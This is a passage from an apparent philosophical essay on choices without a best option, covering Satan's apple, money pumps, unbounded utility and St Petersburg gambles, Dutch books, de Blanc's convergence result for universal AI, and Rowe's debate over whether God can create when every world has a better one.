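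Her preferences also resemble a circle. She prefers taking nothing to taking everything, one piece to nothing, two pieces to one, and so on, with each improvement leading back towards taking everything. No finite part of this series is circular, so her preferences are transitive in the ordinary sense. But someone who can make infinitely many trades with her can use her preferences as a money pump. Suppose she starts out committed to taking every piece. She will pay 1 to switch to taking none, which is 9 better. She will then pay 1/4 to add piece 1, 1/8 to add piece 2, and so on, each time paying half of what the piece is worth to her. She ends up committed to taking every piece again, having paid 1.5 in total.

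Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that circular preferences are irrational. But Eve is also open to a money pump, and her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if the proposed solutions to such puzzles fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

Besides binding, they consider a solution from deliberative dynamics, an approach that the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed. Eve starts with probabilities for her own future choices and works out which choice looks best. She then raises the probability of that choice, recalculates, and continues until nothing changes. Let qₙ be the probability that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. Once she has taken n pieces, the probability that she will take all the rest is

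qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × qₙ₊₃ × …

If every q is 0.99, this product is 0, and her chance of taking even the next 1,000 pieces is less than 1 in 20,000. She can then expect to refuse a piece at some point, so the next piece looks safe and she becomes more likely to take it. But suppose her chance of refusing is 1/2 for piece 1, 1/4 for piece 2, 1/8 for piece 3, and so on. After ten pieces, she has about a 99.9% chance of taking all the rest. If a refusal would end the matter, refusing now looks better, and she becomes less likely to take the next piece.

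Bartha and colleagues prove that her deliberation can come to rest only when every q is 0 or 1. There are infinitely many such resting points, including one where she takes every piece and others where she stops after 10 pieces or a million. Some of them are not good choices by her own calculations, but deliberation still rests there because the updating rule cannot change a probability that has reached 0 or 1. So deliberation can lead Eve to stop, but it doesn't determine where she stops or rule out taking the whole apple.

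In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Bales defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. Arguments from money pumps and Dutch books are pragmatic: they criticise a theory for leading people into foreseeable and avoidable losses. They need an account of why a losing series of choices is irrational, and the natural one is that the agent could have made a series she prefers. But in Satan's apple, Eve could have made a series she prefers whatever she does, even if she takes the first 20 pieces and stops. If the argument shows that Eve is irrational to take every piece, it also shows that she is irrational whatever she does, so it gives no special reason to reject causal decision theory.

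One might answer that taking everything leaves Eve worse off than she was at the start, whereas taking 20 pieces doesn't. Bales replies that this gives the status quo too much importance. A better answer would compare the sizes of the losses. Taking 20 pieces leaves Eve about a millionth short of the supremum, and taking everything leaves her 10 short. A critic can ask her to come within some small margin of the supremum, which rules out taking everything but allows many finite choices. The critic cannot ask this of the woman in Hell, because no finite total is close to infinity. But staying in Hell for ever is worse than leaving on any night, and a critic can object to that without requiring her to choose the best night.

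### Choosing where to stop

Suppose now that, before her first day in Hell, the woman can bind herself to leave after any number of days n, for a total of n. Binding herself saves her from eternal Hell, but she now faces the number game, where every number is worse than the next.

Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that Eve has no best plan either. They compare her with someone whom God allows to live for any finite time of his choosing. If his utility increases with the length of his life but has an upper limit, they can at least advise him to pick a large number. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, they set aside the question of which choice is rational and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one. This leaves the woman where the wine's owner was, without an answer to the question of which finite stopping points are permissible. (Armstrong's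 own answer appeals to the limits of finite minds, so it doesn't help an agent without such limits.)

We might also ask what would make her settle on one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues think this problem is not new, since we already accept that a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay will go to one of them rather than starve. But the donkey loses nothing by choosing either bale, whereas the woman could always have done better by choosing n + 1 instead of n.

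If no agent in an endless chain is the best, we cannot, in general, define the ideal agent as the one that the chain approaches. With numbers below 100, this definition would work if the rules also allowed 100, since agents that name 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on approach one that names 100, and it would do better than all of them. In the uncapped game, the chain doesn't approach any agent that names a finite number. In the deal with God, agents that leave Hell after 1 day, 2 days, 3 days and so on do better and better. But on any given night, all but finitely many of them stay in Hell, so the agent that they approach never leaves and does worse than all of them. Similarly, an Eve who takes the whole apple does worse than every agent in the chain that approaches her.

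## Coin flips and gambles of infinite expected utility

An agent can also pursue ever more utility by taking risks. In the Exploding Exponential Coin Game, which casebash describes in *The Number Choosing Game*, an agent starts with 100 units of utility and may flip a fair coin as often as it likes. Each head triples its utility, but the first tail destroys all of it.

Since each flip gives the agent a 1/2 chance of having three times as much, it multiplies the expected utility by 1.5. The expected utility of committing to n flips is therefore

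EU(n) = (1/2)ⁿ × 100 × 3ⁿ = 100 × 1.5ⁿ

| Flips | Chance of keeping anything | Utility if every flip lands heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 300 | 150 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 900 | 225 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5,904,900 | about 5,767 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 349 billion | about 332,526 |
| Without end | 0 | No final amount | 0 |

One more flip is always better, so there is no best number of flips. An agent that flips forever ends up with nothing, because with probability 1 the coin eventually lands tails.

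Unlike the agent in the number game, an agent that keeps improving its choice here will almost certainly be ruined. Committing to ten flips has a far higher expected utility than committing to two, but the agent is 256 times less likely to keep anything. Most people would stop early, presumably because they dislike risk. That could justify stopping if the prizes were dollars. For someone whose utility is the square root of her wealth in dollars, a flip lowers her expected utility from 10 to about 8.7, so she should keep her $100. But casebash's prizes are in units of utility, which we measure by the lotteries an agent will accept, so an agent that would rather keep 100 than flip for 300 doesn't have the utilities in the story.

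*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends flipping in a similar case. A god offers to flip a coin. Heads will slightly more than double the expected utility in the world, and tails will obliterate the universe. People use this example to argue against maximising utility. The post replies that our intuitions about such stakes are terrible, and that the paradox disappears if we fully accept the premise. This is a fair answer for any fixed number of flips. But someone who accepts an endless series of offers destroys the universe with probability 1, and we can see that this is bad without relying on intuitions about huge numbers.

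The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) describes a favourable gamble that leads to ruin more slowly. For example, suppose that on day n an agent can give up 1 unit for a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 1.5 × 2ⁿ units. She gains 0.5 units on average each day by accepting. But her daily chances of winning add up to only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so even if she plays for ever, she will almost surely win only finitely many times. After her last win she loses 1 unit every day, and eventually her losses exceed her winnings.

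Pruss also considers a game that ends after a fixed number of days. If 100 days of a 200-day game remain, playing them all has an expected utility of 50 units. In the example above, the agent's chance of winning anything in those 100 days is less than 1 in 10³⁰, and if she wins nothing, she loses 100 units.

### Naming a number at random

The agent in the number game could let a coin choose its number. In the discussion of *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a commenter proposed writing down a 1 and then flipping a coin, adding a 0 for each head and stopping at the first tail. The expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 and so on, which is infinite because each term is five times the one before. (casebash credits the idea to Wei Dai and promised to deal with it in a later post, but *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*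 doesn't return to it.)

Smaller prizes are enough. Suppose the agent names 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and in general 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ. Each possible number adds 1 to the expected utility:

EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

This agent always names a finite number, but it has higher expected utility than any agent that names a fixed number. It therefore seems to rank above the whole endless sequence of those agents, as 1 is greater than every number in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

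But another agent can draw a number in the same way and add 1 to it, naming 3 instead of 2, 5 instead of 4, and 9 instead of 8. Both agents have infinite expected utility, so we can't rank them by that, but the second dominates the first because it does better however the coin lands. An agent that adds 2 does better still, and so on without end. A reply to the original proposal pointed out that the same is true of any other random method, since an agent can always use that method and add 1.

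The commenter who proposed randomising asked how anyone could compare two infinite expectations. A respondent suggested averaging the difference between the two results, which here is exactly 1. The respondent accepted that this method would leave some pairs of gambles unranked. Even so, no agent is unbeaten, because adding 1 to any agent's number produces a better agent.

Randomising also gives the agent a new reason never to stop. Suppose it draws an 8 and hasn't announced it yet. Another draw has infinite expected utility, so the agent should discard the 8 and draw again. The same is true of the next number, however large, so an agent that always follows this reasoning never names a number. To collect a prize, it has to settle for a number that it values less than another draw.

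The recommendation to randomise is odd in any case, because an agent that names a billion does better than one that draws a number, except about once in 537 million games.

### A gamble without a price

The random draw is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli explained this by saying that an extra dollar adds less utility the richer we are. His explanation works for these prizes, but if utility has no upper limit, the casino can choose larger prizes whose *utilities* are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

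In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine a buyer, Lin, who values every dollar equally. A shortened gamble that pays nothing if the first n flips all land tails is worth exactly $n to her. The full gamble is better than every shortened one, so it is worth more than any finite number of dollars. But it is certain to pay only a finite sum, so Lin should not give up something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, to get it. This is a reason not to call the gamble's value infinite.

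So whatever Lin offers for the ticket is too much or too little, because the ticket is worth more than any of its possible prizes and less than anything better than all of them. Inventing new infinite numbers for her utilities doesn't help, because each number would still be too low or too high.

### Whether the axioms require a bound

In a comment on the LessWrong page for *The Number Choosing Game*, hairyfigment used gambles of this kind to argue that casebash's game contradicts itself. Utility gets its meaning from axioms about preference, and an agent with unbounded utility can face gambles whose expected utilities don't converge. casebash answered that a scenario isn't contradictory just because our tools don't work on it. Who is right depends on which axioms we use and which gambles they cover.

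Peter Fishburn proved that Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms require bounded utility. In Savage's theory, a gamble may lead to a different outcome in each possible state of the world, so it can have infinitely many possible outcomes. Under one of his axioms, an agent that finds gamble G at least as good as every possible outcome of gamble H must also find G at least as good as H.

Let H be the gamble with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let G be the same gamble, except that it brings only 1 if the first flip lands heads. G is still better than any finite amount of utility, so it is better than every outcome of H and, by the axiom, at least as good as H. But H brings more than G if the first flip lands heads and the same otherwise, so H must be better than G. Bounded utility avoids the contradiction because the utilities of the prizes can't keep doubling forever.

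The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require utility to be bounded if they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Every such gamble has a finite expected utility, however good its outcomes are. But if we extend the axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, unbounded utility violates the axiom of continuity. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Continuity requires that some lottery with a small enough chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, is worse than Bangkok. If we replace Cardiff with a St Petersburg gamble, no such lottery is worse than Bangkok, because even a one in a million chance of that gamble is worth more than any finite amount.

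hairyfigment is therefore only partly right. An agent can have consistent preferences about naming numbers for certain, and about lotteries over finitely many of them. The contradiction appears if we also let it choose from infinitely many numbers at random and expect the same axioms to hold.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a simpler impossibility argument in 2022. It doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function or that it can compare every two options. It needs an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, and the prizes in the coin game will do. Suppose a gamble has these chances:

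| Outcome | Nothing | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 | … |

We can improve every part of this gamble. Where the agent would get nothing, we give them 1 instead. Where they would get a prize, we replace it with a coin flip between the next prize and nothing, which is worth one and a half times as much. The chance of getting nothing is now half of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …, which is 1/3. The chance of 1 is also 1/3, the chance of 3 is half of 1/3, the chance of 9 is half of 1/6, and so on. These are the chances we started with, so the improved gamble is the same as the original. If improving every part of a gamble makes the whole better, this gamble is better than itself.

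An agent with unbounded utility has to reject the principle that improving each of a gamble's infinitely many parts improves the whole gamble. Russell and Isaacs call this principle Countable Independence. The agent can still accept the version for finitely many parts, which is a standard principle of expected utility theory. Whether the agent can reasonably reject the infinite version depends on what happens to agents that reject it.

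### Losing money on good bets

Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. One such set uses a coin flipped until it lands heads, with stakes in units of utility.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head is on flip 1 | 3 if it is on flip 2 |
| 2 | 4 if the first head is on flip 2 | 9 if it is on flip 3 |
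| 3 | 10 if the first head is on flip 3 | 21 if it is on flip 4 |
| 4 | 22 if the first head is on flip 4 | 45 if it is on flip 5 |

The pattern continues without end. In each bet, a win is half as likely as a loss but more than twice as large, so every bet is favourable. Yet an agent that accepts them all loses 1 overall, no matter when the first head comes. If it comes on flip 3, for example, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. (The probability that the coin never lands heads is 0.) The stakes must grow without limit, so nobody could continue the series indefinitely against an agent with bounded utility.

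Accepting only the first n bets has an expected utility of 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Each further bet raises this slightly, but accepting them all brings a utility of −1. As with Satan's apple, there is always a better plan, so a defender of unbounded utility can reply, like Arntzenius and colleagues, that the agent should accept some large finite number of bets.

Russell and Isaacs give an example where this defence isn't available. Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. To make the swap she has to travel to his house and back, which costs $50. Swapping would therefore leave her with B and $50, which she prefers to A, so she sets off. (If she didn't prefer it, we could tell the same story with the tickets reversed.) On the doorstep she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth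 flip, so B pays only $16. A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

Lin would have done the same whatever B paid, so she could have known from the start that she would refuse the swap and lose $50. Unlike the plans in McGee's example, staying at home was not sure to turn out worse than some other plan, yet Lin followed a plan that was certain to do worse than staying at home.

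Lin could try to avoid this by predicting her change of mind and staying at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which this foresight costs her money. The stranger is coming to tell her what A pays, and will then offer to swap it for B if she adds $100. She predicts that she will agree, whatever A pays. At present she thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to avoid meeting him. She could have met him, refused the swap and saved the $50.

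One can argue that Lin isn't irrational if she has no way to bind herself to a plan. Russell and Isaacs reply that the same excuse would work for people who lose money through a finite series of choices. Such losses are the basis of one of the main arguments for the ordinary Sure Thing Principle, which says roughly that if you would prefer one option however some question turned out, you should prefer it before you know the answer. Anyone who accepts that argument when the question has finitely many answers needs a reason to reject it when there are infinitely many, and the number of answers doesn't seem to be such a reason. This is a stronger case against unbounded utility than McGee's.

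This doesn't quite show that utility must be bounded, though. Suppose Maggie would take any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, over a certain trip to the park, and prefers the park to staying at home. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence, even though ordinary numbers can't represent them because the aquarium is infinitely better to her than the park. The principle does rule out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last in comparison with some fixed alternative, such as prospects with utilities 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Russell and Isaacs call the requirement that there be no such series Limitedness.

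### Large utilities that nobody offers

All these examples require someone to offer the agent unlimited prizes, and real agents might reasonably ignore such offers. hairyfigment thought that the commenters who complained about physics had noticed something fundamental about the probabilities of ever larger utilities. If those probabilities fall quickly enough, expected utilities stay finite and utility doesn't need a bound.

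de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that for one kind of open-minded agent they do not fall quickly enough. The agent acts, receives a perception from its environment, acts again, and so on for ever. It doesn't know what its environment is like, but it gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could simulate. There must also be some way to calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities from the program, such as 1/2ⁱ for program number i. Finally, the agent's utility depends on the endless sequence of its perceptions, and a program can find sequences with a utility above any given target.

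The expected utility of a policy is then a sum over environments, where each term is the environment's probability multiplied by the utility the policy would get there. For the sum to be finite, the terms must shrink towards zero. The minimum probabilities shrink at a rate that a computer can calculate. But a short program can produce an enormous number, and the largest number that the first n programs can produce exceeds any function of n that a computer can calculate, for infinitely many n. So in infinitely many environments the utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability, and each of these environments adds at least 1 to the sum.

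The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the agent's utility is also unbounded below. This means the agent can't use expected utility even for everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. Experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of the environments that cause the problem are consistent with everything the agent has seen so far and differ only in what comes next.

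Wei Dai's proposal about random numbers led to a similar worry. If there is any chance that some Omega will one day hand out a random amount with infinite expected value, we already have infinite expected utility whatever we do. The reply was that a gift that doesn't depend on our choices shouldn't affect them. This is right, and the gift disappears when we subtract one option's utility from the other's. But de Blanc's agent also has to consider environments that reward it enormously for taking the umbrella and others that reward it enormously for leaving the umbrella at home, and these don't cancel out.

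We can question the assumptions. De Blanc thinks the most doubtful assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like caring about how your family appears to you and not about your family. The agent could also give a hypothesis a lower probability just because it involves a large utility. That might make the sum finite, but the agent's beliefs about the world would then depend on what it wants.

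### The case for unbounded utility

Some arguments for a bound on utility are weak. Russell and Isaacs point out that a bound makes the mathematics easier, which doesn't show that rationality requires one. Showing that actual people have limited desires wouldn't be enough either, because a theory of rationality should also cover agents who might have existed. They also distrust the intuition that nobody should pay much for a tiny chance of something huge, because people are bad at judging large quantities. In one experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

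Some preferences that seem reasonable also require unbounded utility. Despite his Dutch book, McGee thought it unreasonable to require a bound. He argued that a bound would commit us to giving up a thousand years of happiness, if they were far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. Suppose n thousand years of happiness have a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which never reaches 1, and a Snickers bar always adds a millionth. The twenty-first thousand years add only about half a millionth, so the agent should prefer the Snickers bar to them, but that preference hardly seems rationally required.

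As Russell and Isaacs note, McGee's example assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility however long and happy the person's life will be. An example from Arntzenius and colleagues avoids this assumption. Methuselah would give up a guaranteed $1 for any chance of living longer, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. If his utility were bounded, some chances would be too small to be worth $1, however many years he might gain. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences perfectly acceptable, and are moved even more by similar cases about saving large numbers of people. But preferences like his also allow a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes are years of life, and he can then lose in the same way as Lin. Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think.

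In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty extends beyond expected utility theory. They call an approach timid if, past some point, no increase in a prize can make up for even a slight fall in the chance of getting it. An approach is reckless if a large enough prize can always make a tiny chance worth taking. Expected utility theory is timid if utility is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded. They argue that St Petersburg-style problems arise very generally for reckless approaches once payoffs are unbounded.

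Timid approaches tend to require implausibly extreme aversion to risk, yet they still recommend some long shots. They can also make our choices depend on distant events we cannot affect. For example, suppose n units of good in the universe have a utility of n/(n + 1), and we can either add 1 unit for certain or take a 1/2 chance of adding 3. If there is nothing good elsewhere, the certain unit is better, with a utility of 0.5 against 0.375. If a distant galaxy already contains 100 units, the gamble is slightly better, so we would have to know about the galaxy to decide what to do here.

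Another way to keep unbounded utility is to limit the gambles that expected utility theory has to cover. An agent could maximise expected utility when it is finite, use dominance where it applies, and accept that some other gambles have no ranking. This gap in the theory would be modest if such gambles were rare, but de Blanc's result suggests that an agent that rules nothing out may face them everywhere.

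*How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* proposes a way to set finite lower and upper limits on the value of gambles advertised as having no expectation, even if there is some chance that the people offering them will honour every promise. It assumes that only so much utility can accrue in a fixed time, and that there is some chance that the expected utilities of all possible gambles share a common limit. It then applies anthropic reasoning, which treats facts about our own existence and situation as evidence, to the gambles on offer. This method is useful to someone who doubts such an offer, but not to casebash's players, who know that the host will pay.

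### What a bound would leave

If a rational agent's utility must be bounded, several of these problems disappear. No host could offer 1, 2, 3 and so on in utility, and no series of bets could have stakes that grow without limit. The coin game would have a best number of flips. If utility cannot go above 1,000, the agent should commit to two flips, which have an expected utility of 225, because a third would leave it with a 1/8 chance of at most 1,000, worth at most 125. Random numbers would have finite expected utilities, and de Blanc's sums would converge.

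Bounding utility would not guarantee a best option in every set of options. Satan's apple, Heaven or Hell and the game with numbers below 100 already have bounded utilities, so a bound would not change them. Drawing a number below 100 at random wouldn't help either, because the average of numbers below 100 is also below 100, and a higher number is still available.

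## Creating a world when there is no best one

casebash's argument that no player of the number game is perfectly rational assumes that whoever makes the better choice is the better agent. Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar step since the 1980s, because it seems to threaten the existence of God. On the traditional view, God is necessarily all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Suppose that for every world God could create there is a better one, perhaps because adding another happy creature always improves a world. Whatever God creates, he could have created something better, and it may seem to follow that there could have been a better creator.

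The seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, including God's choices. He thought that a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay, if such a case were possible, would starve because it had no reason to choose either. God likewise needs a reason to choose one world over all the others. Leibniz concluded in his *Theodicy* that there must be a best possible world, since otherwise God would not have created any. If worlds get better without end, God has a good reason to create the thousandth world rather than nothing, but no reason to create it rather than the next, better one.

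### Rowe's principle

We can reject Leibniz's demand for a sufficient reason and still face an argument from William Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, which has three premises:

1. For every world that God could create, there is a better one that he could have created instead.
2. If an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being.
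3. There could not be a morally better being than God.

Therefore, if God exists, he has not created a world. But a good world is better than none, so a being that created one would be better than a God who created none. Rowe concludes that no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.

Rowe's second premise, which he calls Principle B, does not imply that the creator did anything wrong, because someone who fulfils every duty may still be less good than someone who does more than duty requires. So saying that every good world is permissible to create does not answer Rowe.

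Norman Kretzmann and Thomas Morris objected that if there is no best world, we can't fault God for not creating one. Usul defended the players of the number game similarly. Rowe agrees that failing to do the impossible is not a defect, but points out that God could have created a better world than he did. To answer this, Morris needs a stronger claim, that failing to do *better* is a defect only if it is possible to do one's best. Rowe tests this claim with a creator who can make any world in an endless series of good ones and deliberately makes the worst. That world contains one moment of pleasure for some lower animal, and the creator could just as easily have made the millionth world. He can truthfully say that no world is best, but it is hard to believe that he is perfectly good.

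The example counts heavily against Morris's claim, but it does not establish Principle B. We can think that making the first world shows a lack of goodness without thinking the same about making the millionth. Principle B applies equally to both, since some world is better than the millionth too.

A believer could instead deny that worlds get better without end. Morris suggested that God's nature limits what is possible. If God must exist and could not create a bad world, then bad worlds are impossible, however easily we can imagine them. Rowe extends this reasoning to good worlds. If God could not create a world when a better one was available, then worlds cannot get better without end, and the actual world must be the best possible. Rowe says few people are prepared to believe this, given how much evil the world contains.

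### Jove and Juno

Klaas Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, divides the inference from a better world to a better creator into two steps:

- If the world that a being created could have been better, then, other things being equal, its act of creation could have been better.
- If its act of creation could have been better, then, other things being equal, the being could have been better.

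It is easy to miss the first step, because "doing something less good" can mean either making a worse world or acting less well. (*God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) also finds an important ambiguity in Rowe's use of such a phrase.)

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder (1994) use a story to argue that a creator can be unsurpassable even if the world it creates is not. Jove is good, all-powerful and all-knowing. He sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those where some inhabitants' lives are not worth living, and numbers the rest from the worst upwards. Then he builds a device that picks a number at random and creates the corresponding world. It picks 777. Juno does the same, but her device picks 999.

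Juno's world is better than Jove's, but only by luck. The Howard-Snyders compare two drunk drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other gets home safely. Even if we should punish the first more severely, we shouldn't conclude that he is a worse person. Nor would Mother Teresa have been a worse person if someone had assassinated her in 1990 and she had helped fewer people as a result. Rowe accepts that Jove and Juno are equally good. *No best world* (Leftow 2005) also appeals to moral luck in rejecting Rowe's principle.

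A creator who made nothing would not be better than Jove either. The Howard-Snyders argue that there are good reasons to prefer a world of happy creatures to an empty one, and that an unsurpassably good being would want someone else to love.

The Howard-Snyders then ask whether Jove should have looked for a better device, or built a device to choose among devices. He has to stop somewhere, and may have to pick a device arbitrarily. But if he can do that, he could have picked a world arbitrarily. The Howard-Snyders accept this, and say that creating world 777 directly would not have reflected badly on Jove.

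But without the device, Jove can't attribute the result to luck, because he chose 777 himself. The Howard-Snyders' other defence is that a creator who rejected every world with a better alternative would never create anything, which would be far worse. This gives Jove a good reason to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that stopping at 777 is as good as stopping at 888.

### Thor and the higher standard

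The third creator, Thor, makes world 888 without a device. Making a better world than Jove's can't by itself make Thor a better being, since Juno made a better world than either of them and is no better than Jove. But perhaps deliberate choice is better than chance. We would think more of a parent who chose her son's school on its merits than of one who drew lots.

The Howard-Snyders reply that Thor's reason for choosing 888 matters. If he rejected 777 because 888 is better, he should also have rejected 888 for 999, and so on forever. If he chose 888 because he likes its waterfalls and jagged peaks, that doesn't make him better or more rational than Jove.

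Rowe answers that Thor has a higher standard. In Rowe's 2002 version of the story, Thor considers worlds 1 to 800 unacceptable because he could create better ones, and he lets a device choose from the rest. Rowe compares this with his own standard for apples. He never brings home Jonathan apples when tastier Gala apples are available, but he would take a Jonathan over no apple. Jove will settle for any good world, so Rowe thinks Thor is the better being.

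The story doesn't include the chances, so suppose each device starts at the lowest world its owner accepts and moves up one world at a time, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each. Suppose too that a world's value equals its number.

| Creator | Lowest world accepted | Average value of the result | World created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jove | 1 | 1,000 | 777 |
| Juno | 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Thor | 801 | 1,800 | 888 |

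Luck explains why Juno's world is better than Jove's and Thor's, but not why Jove accepted a 55% chance of world 800 or lower when he could have ruled those worlds out.

But if Thor is better than Jove because he rules out the first 800 worlds, a creator who rules out the first 1,600 is better than Thor, and so on without end. Comparing creators' standards instead of the worlds they create therefore still leaves no best creator. Rowe welcomes this result because he thinks no creator can be unsurpassable if for every world there is a better one.

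In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), the Howard-Snyders ask why Thor sets his cut-off at 888. (Kraay notes that the cut-off varies in the debate.) If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, the same reason would make him reject 888 too. If he has no reason, they think his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. He needs a principle that supports this cut-off without supporting ever higher ones. Their examples of such principles include that no creature should suffer pointlessly and that every creature should be as happy as it could be. If there are only finitely many principles like these, Jove can adopt the highest and Thor can't have a higher one. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to believe that there are infinitely many.

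Rowe replies that an infinite series of standards may be odd but is not impossible, and that anyone who accepts infinitely many worlds has little basis for objecting to one. Kraay thinks a better answer is that some features that make a world good come in degrees without a maximum, and each degree gives another standard. A creator could require every creature to have a thousand happy years, for example, or two thousand. Kraay adds that even a creator with the highest possible standard could improve the device by adding 1 to whatever number it picks. The agents that drew numbers at random could outdo one another in the same way.

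Edward Wierenga defended Jove differently, suggesting that there may be no lowest acceptable world, just as the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … has no smallest member. Infinitely many acceptable worlds would then lie below each cut-off, so Thor does not reject more of them than Jove does. Kraay answers that this reasoning would also make 1 and 800 equal, since each is larger than infinitely many numbers and smaller than infinitely many others.

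The Howard-Snyders are right that it is hard to justify a line at exactly 800 or 888. But one arbitrary standard can still be higher than another. If one of two equally rich people gives $1,000 to charity because it is a round number, and the other gives $1 because it is the smallest note, the first is probably more generous. Thor's standard could be better than Jove's in the same way, even though Thor can't explain why his isn't higher.

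### The perfect mother

Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, rejects Rowe's principle in any form. He first restates it to allow for a God who leaves some things to chance or to his creatures' free choices. Such a God settles the minimum goodness of his creation, but not exactly how good it will be. In the table, Jove guarantees a value of at least 1 and Thor a value of at least 801. Under the restated principle, a God is morally surpassable if he guarantees one minimum when he could have guaranteed a higher one.

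Van Inwagen then describes Susan, whose friends consider her a perfect mother. The Devil tells her that he has multiplied the probability that her son will come to a bad end by some huge number, and that he will now divide it by any number she names. If the probability is now 1 in 10, naming a million would reduce it to 1 in 10 million. Susan doesn't know how large the Devil's number was, so the larger the number she names, the better. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one, but van Inwagen thinks that whether she is a perfect mother depends only on what she is like in herself, and that God's goodness likewise depends only on what God is like.

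Van Inwagen's example is convincing if Susan names a googolplex. If she named 2, we would wonder how much she cares about her son. Her number can be evidence of her character, as Morris recognised when he proposed that the goodness of an agent's actions expresses the agent's own goodness. So the example shows that a mother can be perfect even though she could have done better, but it doesn't show that her choice of number is irrelevant.

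The example suggests that a better choice need not indicate a better agent. A mother who names a googolplex and one who names a googolplex plus 1 presumably love their children equally, so the choices can keep improving without the mothers improving. However, subtracting 1 enough times takes us from a googolplex down to 2. If a mother who names 2 cares less, then either one of those subtractions makes a difference, which is hard to believe, or each mother in a series can be as good as the one before her while the last is worse than the first.

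### A reason to choose less than the best

Defenders of God often say that he may create any world that is good enough. In *Can God Satisfice?* (2013), Kraay argued that nobody had shown that a perfect being could properly satisfice. In *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, Chris Tucker agrees with Kraay about satisficing but thinks these defences do not need it.

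Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for agents who aim at a good enough result purely for its own sake. He uses "motivated submaximization" for agents who aim at as much good as they can get but have a reason to take less than the best. Robert Adams suggested, for example, that God might create a world that is less than the best out of love for the particular creatures in it. Tucker argues that the lack of a best option is itself a reason to take a lesser one. In his version of the number game, a genie offers you any level of welfare you like. If you want your life to go as well as possible, you should name some enormous level rather than refuse.

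He applies the same reasoning to suffering. In earlier work, van Inwagen compared God to a legislature that wants to deter armed assault. For any penalty that would work, a slightly smaller one may work too. Similarly, God may need some suffering to achieve a good purpose, but there may be no least amount that would be enough. Tucker thinks God could then choose some low amount arbitrarily. As in the game with numbers below 100, God could come as close to the limit as he likes, which he can't do if worlds get better without limit.

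The lack of a best option gives God a reason to stop somewhere, but that reason applies equally to stopping at world 1. Tucker says the agent should choose a very high value, which rules out world 1 but doesn't answer the satisficer's old question of how high is high enough. In *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* (2024), Kraay asks whether Tucker's distinction can defeat the arguments for atheism. Kraay (2005) had found none of the published replies to Rowe decisive, but thought Rowe needed to defend his argument further.

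### Goodness and rationality

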